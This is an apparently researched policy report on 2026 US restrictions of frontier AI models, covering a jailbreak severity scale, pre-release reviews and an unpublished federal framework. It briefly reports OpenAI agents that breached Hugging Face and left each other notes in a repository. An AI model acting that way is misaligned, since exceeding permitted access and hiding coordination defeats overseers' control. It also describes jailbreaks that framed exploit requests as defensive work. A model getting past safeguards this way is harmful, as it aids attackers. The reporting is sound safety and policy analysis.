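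*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported some of Anthropic's own examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Help with an attack that common tutorials already explain is rated CJS-0. Another example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same answer today adds nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

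The table shows how Amazon's technique might score under the draft. The scores are an illustration based on the public facts, not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

| Criterion | Facts from June | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Three other models found the same vulnerabilities, and eight wrote the same exploit demonstration. | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked for several vulnerabilities, but produced only one exploit demonstration. | Low |
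| Ease of weaponisation | Presenting the task as ordinary defensive work takes little skill, but the researchers still had to do several steps by hand. | Low to medium |
| Discoverability | Amazon found the technique within about two days of the launch, but few outsiders saw the details. | Low to medium |

The first score alone determines the rating, which is CJS-0. By this measure, the finding that led to the shutdown of two models was only informational. The result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute and ran the comparison with other models itself. But the rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do should not take priority over one that does.

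The government could accept the scale and still object to the score, because the capability score depends on what a jailbreak has been shown to provide, while officials were worried about what else might get past Fable 5's safeguards. In the same document, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5 should block because they are risky, even though defenders also need them. Amazon's researchers had therefore obtained one answer of a kind the safeguards were supposed to stop. Someone assessing whether the safeguards work would count that as a failure, even if a small and much weaker model could have written the same code.

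An assessor might use the power to raise the level in such a case, but the draft is unclear on whether that power still applies once scoring has stopped at zero. Its treatment of Log4Shell also implies that the same jailbreak gets a lower score as strong models spread, even though attackers as a whole can do more than before.

Resilient Cyber called the four criteria a solid foundation but said they left out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. CVSS had the same weakness, and the US government has since stopped using it to set its agencies' repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber also argued that an independent body should own the scale, since the companies whose models it rates have an interest in low scores. Its writer preferred OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security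 standards. He is a founding member of OWASP's competing project for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

For the most severe jailbreaks on the scale, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. Anthropic and its partners do not appear to have published a finished version of the scale by early December 2026, and there is no public sign that the government adopted it.

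### Access to Mythos 5 after July

From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone. But it restored the model only to the US organisations approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after lifting the formal controls. Anthropic also had its own reasons for caution, since it had never planned to offer the model to the general public.

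Access to Mythos 5 widened over the summer. By 28 July the network security company SonicWall (2026) was testing it for defensive work as a member of Project Glasswing. On 21 August Anthropic added the model to Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for flaws, and announced that the model would soon be available through partners' security tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The company also launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

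Claude Security was then in public beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so the change brought Mythos 5 to many companies outside Glasswing. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reported that customers had to connect the tool to the code repositories they wanted it to examine. A tool that scans code chosen by the customer is easier to control than a chat window where users can ask for anything.

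On 6 October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with a wider application system, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access through its Cyber Verification Program. Those who qualify get models with fewer blocking classifiers, including Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. Life scientists vetted by Anthropic can also use the current version, Mythos 5.2, through a separate programme.

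## How OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was held to approved customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved customers. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, and the company agreed, though no published order required it to.

The limits applied to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper middle option, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

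### The request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect that officials would have to approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20.

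The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch while the administration built a framework for testing new models, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June. Both offices advise the president and coordinate federal agencies, but neither licenses products.

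Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, but Anthropic itself had decided to keep that model from the public.

Altman told OpenAI's staff about the plan at a question-and-answer session on 24 June, according to The Information, which broke the story. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general launch a couple of weeks later.

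Altman also spoke to Lutnick that Wednesday. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In The Information's sharper account, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited launch when Lutnick called and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. If that is right, the agreement of the two White House offices was not enough even for a small preview. Neither account mentions Lutnick threatening export controls.

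The administration gave no detailed public reason. A White House official told reporters only that it was working with AI companies on "shared approaches" to the challenges of the technology, according to Quartz. Axios's source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, linked the delay to fears that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to exploit software flaws. Lutnick had given the same reason for the order to Anthropic.

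That reason fits Sol much better than the two smaller models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, according to results the company published in July. Officials might still have worried about a cheap model that attackers could run in bulk, but nobody has said so publicly.

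### The approved customers

OpenAI's announcement does not name the first customers or say what kinds of organisations they were. These customers could use the models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, also listed Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as a way to access them. GPT-5.6 was not available in ChatGPT during the preview.

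The approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. These were more sensitive than the version the public got later, and checking customers' identities made sense for the same reason as it did for Mythos 5. It is harder to see why a company needed individual approval to use Luna with its safeguards on.

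Nobody has published the criteria for approving customers. OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list of names and got feedback, but that they could not share details of how the White House decided, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Officials may have looked for ties to China, but this is an inference from the earlier argument over a South Korean company's access to Mythos.

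The treatment of foreign customers is also unclear. OpenAI planned to expand the list in the second week and include some international partners, whereas Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 contained only US institutions. But on 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) still described a preview for about 20 partners, so the expansion may have been small or may not have happened. At least one foreign body, the UK AI Security Institute, had early access to Sol and tested it before the public launch.

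Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 was about five times as long as the list for GPT-5.6, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was the model that had first alarmed US officials. Anthropic had been choosing and vetting Mythos partners since April, which may explain the difference. OpenAI was starting a new list, and officials were checking each name.

### What CAISI and other testers did

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, ran more tests before the public launch. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, a source told Axios. As with Fable 5, CAISI does not appear to have published what it tested or what it found.

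On 9 July, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). The changes might have fixed a serious gap that CAISI found, or they might have been adjustments OpenAI would have made anyway. OpenAI had planned to have people attack the safeguards for about two more weeks before the public launch (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

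Other testers provided much better public evidence, which OpenAI summarised on launch day in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document on the models' abilities and risks. The company rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model would count as Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Sol searched for flaws in browsers and other widely used software for days at a time and found promising leads, but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

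Outside testers differed on how much better Sol was than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks. The security company Irregular thought Sol was about equal or slightly stronger. The UK AI Security Institute found a larger improvement. In its tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never completed a second simulation, which had more of the defences a real company would have.

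These results make "Mythos-like" a debatable description. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. But Mythos had completed both of the UK institute's simulated attacks and Sol had not, though the institute may have changed its simulations between the tests. Roytburg and Nolan thought Sol was slightly behind Mythos 5. Whether the description fits matters because an official had told Axios that the administration did not consider GPT-5.5 a national security threat, and by Irregular's measure Sol was not much more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

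The results of the safeguard tests are harder to reconcile with the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic. In every round of testing, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks that got Sol to help with prohibited cybersecurity work, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Two weeks before GPT-5.6's preview, the government had forced Fable 5 offline over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic said nobody had found a universal one.

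The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI because the institute's testers had information that a real attacker lacks. They could see how the safeguards classified each attempt and read the reasoning of the AI system that reviewed suspicious conversations. OpenAI also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. An attacker using the best one could at first solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After OpenAI's fixes, the figure fell to zero.

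The government let GPT-5.6 launch publicly even though a respected tester expected further universal jailbreaks, so it cannot have required unbreakable safeguards. Perhaps officials had become more realistic about jailbreaks since 12 June, or thought a gap in Sol's safeguards would expose less than a gap in Fable 5's. Publishing CAISI's findings might settle the question.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said in its announcement of 26 June that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step". It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because it "keeps the best tools" from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI complied because it believed this was the best way to reach a broad launch within weeks. In the meantime, it would work with the administration on a repeatable process under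 the president's June executive order.

The point about defenders rests on OpenAI's view that Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If so, wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and each week of delay keeps the better tool from most defenders. OpenAI added in July that this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

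The argument is sensible, but it would also support giving defenders a short head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The June preview would have given some defenders a useful head start if its 20 customers were banks, software makers and power companies, but it might have done much less for security if they were OpenAI's largest commercial customers.

OpenAI did not publicly challenge the government's right to ask. In a memo to staff, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model", but by 9 July he sounded fairly content. He told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and guessed that the next launch would go more smoothly. Anthropic had asked for much the same on the night of 12 June, but it wanted the process set out in statute, which Altman did not ask for in that interview.

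### How voluntary it was

The restriction ended informally, as it had begun. Axios reported on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the models, and OpenAI announced late that night that it would launch them publicly on Thursday. By the morning of 8 July in Europe, Stan had reported that the Commerce Department had approved the release.

The White House objected to this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about a launch's timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

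As far as the public record shows, OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI was complying with a request, while Anthropic had faced a binding order. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI itself described its situation as voluntary.

OpenAI may have limited the release partly by choice. It had begun showing the model to officials before Anthropic's models went offline, and it already thought it might have to stagger the launch. Anthropic had voluntarily limited the release of Mythos Preview in April, so cautious launches were becoming normal for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI's announcement also mentioned uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools, and the UK institute was finding serious jailbreaks, so the company might reasonably have wanted a few more weeks with a small group of customers.

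OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products to a government order. Lutnick, who signed that order, then called Altman to warn him about going ahead without more approvals. Altman would have thought of export controls even if Lutnick didn't mention them. Techopedia called OpenAI's case "a different process but the same pressure". At the House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler openly linked the voluntary process to his bureau's powers.

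OpenAI's stated reason for complying also implies some pressure. If the company had been free to choose, it could have made GPT-5.6 broadly available soonest by simply launching it broadly. Limiting it to 20 customers was the "strongest path" only if refusing was likely to bring a longer delay or something worse. OpenAI did not answer when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

Each reading fits a different part of the arrangement. OpenAI might well have staggered the launch without being asked. It is much less likely to have chosen to submit its customers' names to the White House and wait for approval, since it had not expected that condition and criticised it on the first day. Accepting that condition was voluntary only in the sense that OpenAI could legally have refused and risked action by the Commerce Department.

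Altman's memo and the White House statement also contradict each other. If the government was approving access customer by customer, OpenAI did not fully control the scope of the launch. The White House had a reason to deny granting permission, because the president's order rules out that kind of licensing. OpenAI would rather have staff and customers blame Washington for a delay than suspect a problem with the model. But Altman wrote his memo for employees while the process was under way, and OpenAI executives described the exchange of names to reporters the same week. OpenAI's account is more specific, and the White House official did not explain what the feedback on those names was if it was not approval.

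The informal request to OpenAI also let the government restrict American companies' access directly, which its export powers did not. On paper, the June order to Anthropic restricted only foreign persons and access from abroad. A company in the United States with only American staff therefore needed no licence to use Fable 5, but it could not use GPT-5.6 until it was on the approved list or the preview ended. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos.

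The restrictions disrupted OpenAI's customers much less than Anthropic's. The government acted before OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.6, so no product stopped working, and customers could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited.

### The two restrictions compared

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | An is-informed letter from the commerce secretary under export law, with criminal and civil penalties for a breach. | A request from ONCD and OSTP, with no known legal penalty for refusing. |
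| **Timing** | Three days after launch. | Before launch. |
| **People excluded** | On paper, foreign persons and anyone outside the United States. In practice, all customers. | Everyone except about 20 approved customers, including most American companies. |
| **Stated reason** | In the letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. In conversation, a jailbreak of Fable 5. | No detailed public reason. A source cited "Mythos-like" capability and the need to check the safeguards. |
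| **Duration** | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, with access returning from 1 July. Approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 again after 14 days. | 13 days, from the limited launch on 26 June to the public launch on 9 July. News of the clearance came on 7 July. |
| **Condition for ending** | None in the letter, which applied "until further notice". Officials variously asked for a repair of the jailbreak and for time to secure government systems. | None published. OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch unless further testing raised concerns. |

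## The executive order and the unpublished review process

In June the administration dealt with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models one at a time, by letter and phone call. But on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump had told his agencies to build a regular process. Executive Order 14409 gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new frontier models. The White House says they finished on time, but it did not publish the framework.

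### How a 90-day draft became a 30-day window

ONCD, the White House's cybersecurity office, did much of the early work. In late April it met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups to discuss the risks of models such as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The plan would not have covered every model a company offers the public.

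The administration already had a way to test new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let the government test theirs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. It also mentioned reports that officials were considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would have been a much bigger step.

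Later in May ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the smaller American developer Reflection AI and others on a planned executive order. The order would have let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release, according to a report by The Information, summarised by Reuters in teiss' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. Trump was to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the signing.

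The draft Trump abandoned had a 90-day window for government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days as mandatory testing. If so, the final order dropped a requirement as well as shortening the period. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) reports that the Council on Foreign Relations attributed the withdrawal to concern that the draft would make the United States less competitive with China.

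In 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A 90-day wait would have taken up most or all of the time between these launches.

Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June without a ceremony. The Next Web reported that this ended weeks of conflict inside the White House. The final order gave the government early access to the strongest models, as some officials had wanted, but no power to hold a model back.

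### What the order provides

The full text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, calls for a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

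*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stressed that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasted the secret benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule also had a public threshold, which developers could check by counting the arithmetic operations in their own training runs, whereas under Trump's order they have to ask the government.

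There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If the hacking tests were published, adversaries could learn which attacks American officials worry about most, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. Neither argument applies as clearly to the procedure for submitting a model.

Designation by itself obliges a developer to do nothing. The agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could take three steps:

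1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

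Many reports got the second step wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, for example, put the government's access 30 days before public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, correctly describes a preview for the US government before any other trusted partner.

The difference matters because developers now often give selected organisations a model weeks before everyone else. Suppose a company plans to give a group of banks access on 1 October and launch publicly on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September. Under the common misreading, it would get the model on 2 October, a day after the banks. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no waiting time between the partners' access and the public launch.

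In the third step, the developer and officials choose the next partners together, but the text does not specify who prevails if they disagree. ONCD and the White House science office went further in June, before the framework existed, when they had OpenAI submit its list of GPT-5.6 customers for approval.

Section 2 of the order, which covers defence, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with the NSA, CISA, ONCD and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need repair first and help distribute the repairs. Without this coordination, many organisations may scan the same widely used program with similar models and send its maintainers duplicate reports of the same flaw, while other programs go unchecked.

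Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are slow to install software fixes and were unlikely to be on a list of large corporate partners.

### Why Commerce could still require a licence

Officials quote section 3(c) when they describe the process as voluntary. Under that section, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

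The executive order and Lutnick's action are legally compatible. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not prohibit licensing under another law, and Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act and the export regulations. Section 5 also preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The order does not affect whether export law allowed what he did.

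The White House official who argued in July that the order rules out mandatory licensing overstated its effect. Trump could have instructed Lutnick, his commerce secretary, not to license models under export law, but he did not do so in this order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so Anthropic could not have sued Lutnick for violating section 3(c), even if it had thought he was doing so.

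Still, a company that read the executive order in early June would have had good reason to be surprised by the export order on 12 June. A licence to let foreigners use a model is in substance a licence to distribute it, and distribution is one of the activities listed in section 3(c) of the executive order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. The export order made that more plausible, because developers now knew what Commerce could do if they declined the voluntary review.

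The order gave Commerce only a small role. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of section 3 and required them to consult other offices, including Commerce through NIST. A developer could therefore satisfy the agencies that ran the voluntary process and still get a letter from Commerce, which had only advised on it.

### The talks in July and the meeting of 4 August

On 1 July the Financial Times reported that the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models. An announcement was possible within a week, according to the summary in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), but the agencies took the whole month.

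Officials became involved in decisions about access before the framework was in place. CNBC reported in mid-July that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the latest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases. This does not directly contradict the report, since officials can choose a model's early users without formally approving its launch.

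The same week, the White House launched the clearinghouse, about two weeks after the order's deadline for forming it.

By late July the agencies had a draft of the framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it. On Monday 3 August the White House announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, Saturday 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

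Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had yet to see the details. This is consistent with the earlier comments if the companies had read a draft but not the final version. A later Axios report supports that explanation, saying that industry sent back marked-up copies and officials then presented the finished document.

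Officials presented the framework at staff-level meetings at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies took part, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework. Nobody could scan or photograph it, and Axios reported in September that even the companies it was meant for were therefore relying largely on memory.

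A company deciding whether to hand over its most valuable product for a voluntary review would normally want its lawyers to read the terms first. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry expected firms outside the briefing to stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. At the same meeting, officials told the companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

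The order does not require this secrecy. Trump classified the benchmark but not the framework. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". An official conceded to Axios on 3 August that the framework is unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

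In early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

### What has leaked

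Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who spoke to Axios on 4 August. Many later articles repeat that report, though Nolan's own source confirmed parts of it. The table compares these accounts with the text of the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. |
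| **Open models** | No exemption. | Excluded. Nothing in the framework restricts them after release. |
| **Government access** | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners. | A 30-day review before release, on a version as close to the final one as possible. |
| **Reviewers** | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered. | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single office in charge. |
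| **Security** | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. | Storage in high-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. |
| **Trusted partners** | The developer and the government choose them together. | No public list. It is unclear whether foreign governments qualify. |

The sources agreed that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the definition amounts to "you know what I mean", with the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The classified threshold may clarify the terms for companies that officials have briefed on it. Other companies have only the undefined terms to go on, and some developers with less advanced systems expect never to hear more.

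It is less clear whose employees the access limits would cover. Nolan took them to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a significant concession, since developers use new models internally for months before launch, partly to build the next ones. But Axios listed the limits next to secure storage and access logs, and the order calls for protection against insiders. The limits could just as well apply to government employees, to keep them from copying or misusing a company's model.

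Companies do need some protection of that kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about AI models could attract attackers. Participants might also face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests.

The framework excluded open models, including the models that worried many officials most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who thought the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. This is fair, because a voluntary scheme works only on companies that want the US government's goodwill.

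The exclusion makes less sense for an American company that plans to publish its weights. A review of its model could make a difference only before release, because the company cannot repair the safeguards on other people's copies. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would start to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

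The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by a model before its launch, Axios reported in September. Sources raised this because OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model could not complete their assigned security tasks and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. A review of nearly finished models in the 30 days before release comes too late to catch an incident like this. The White House told Axios that it was still working with industry on how to implement the framework.

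### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

The clearest public example is the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. Sam Altman confirmed the day before that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

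Astra was a serious test for the new arrangement because it is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's own safeguards and its internal and external jailbreak tests, but does not mention the government's review.

Neither side has published how long the review took or what it found. The launch came 30 days after the White House meeting of 4 August, which left just enough time for a full-length review under the finished framework. That timing could be a coincidence. OpenAI may have given officials access earlier under its existing testing agreement, and it also had its own reasons to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was delaying the model. At that time, companies still did not know how to start a review,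 how long it would last or who would carry it out.

OpenAI did launch Astra, giving it to a limited set of organisations on the first day and planning to open it to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company did not say who chose those organisations. The weaker GPT-5.6 had gone through a longer and stricter preview.

Several things could explain the lighter treatment. Officials could examine Astra before anyone outside OpenAI depended on a launch date, whereas much of GPT-5.6's testing took place during its preview. OpenAI had also made the safeguards stricter. At launch, Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits; Amazon's researchers had caused a great deal of trouble by getting one from Fable 5. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders in the following weeks through Daybreak, its access programme for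 cybersecurity work. It is unknown whether the government asked for the stricter safeguards.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month. Neither company appears to have described a government review of these models. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June make a review of Mythos 5.2 likely if the company considered the model advanced enough to trigger them.

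Other developers had the opportunity to take part. Google commented on the draft framework, Meta attended the August meeting, and xAI has an agreement with the government on testing. This does not establish whether any of them submitted a particular model, how long officials kept it or whether the company changed anything afterwards. The administration publishes no list of reviewed models, so a company that has not mentioned a review could have skipped it or could have completed one without saying so.

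### The request to keep models from British testers

The order's reference to "other trusted partners" raised the question of when allied governments would get access to the models. For a few weeks in the autumn, they were behind the US government.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). About two weeks later, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. This may be why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, though it is not clear when the White House first made the request.

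In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave the more practical reason that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This matches the executive order, under which the government sees a covered model first.

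The government thereby gave up some useful testing, as the British institute's work on GPT-5.6 had shown. If the American review lasts until shortly before launch, an institute that has to wait its turn has little or no time to test the model while the developer can still fix any problems it finds.

The administration reversed itself in October. American developers can again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). As with GPT-5.6, officials published no order when they restricted who could use a model or when they lifted the restriction.

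### The NSA's request on cryptography research

In early December the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times broke the story, which Digg summarised in "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports" (December 2026).

While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. In their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", published on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

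The NSA runs the classified benchmark under Trump's order, but the order gives it no authority over what companies research, and there is no known legal penalty for refusing the request. Still, the companies have to consider the request knowing that the NSA's director decides which of their models count as covered, and that the agency was reportedly pressing for export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out.

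## Arguments for and against the restrictions

Officials never published a full defence of the restrictions they imposed in June. The best arguments for them come mostly from people who study cyber conflict, and a few come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models the government took offline.

### The security case

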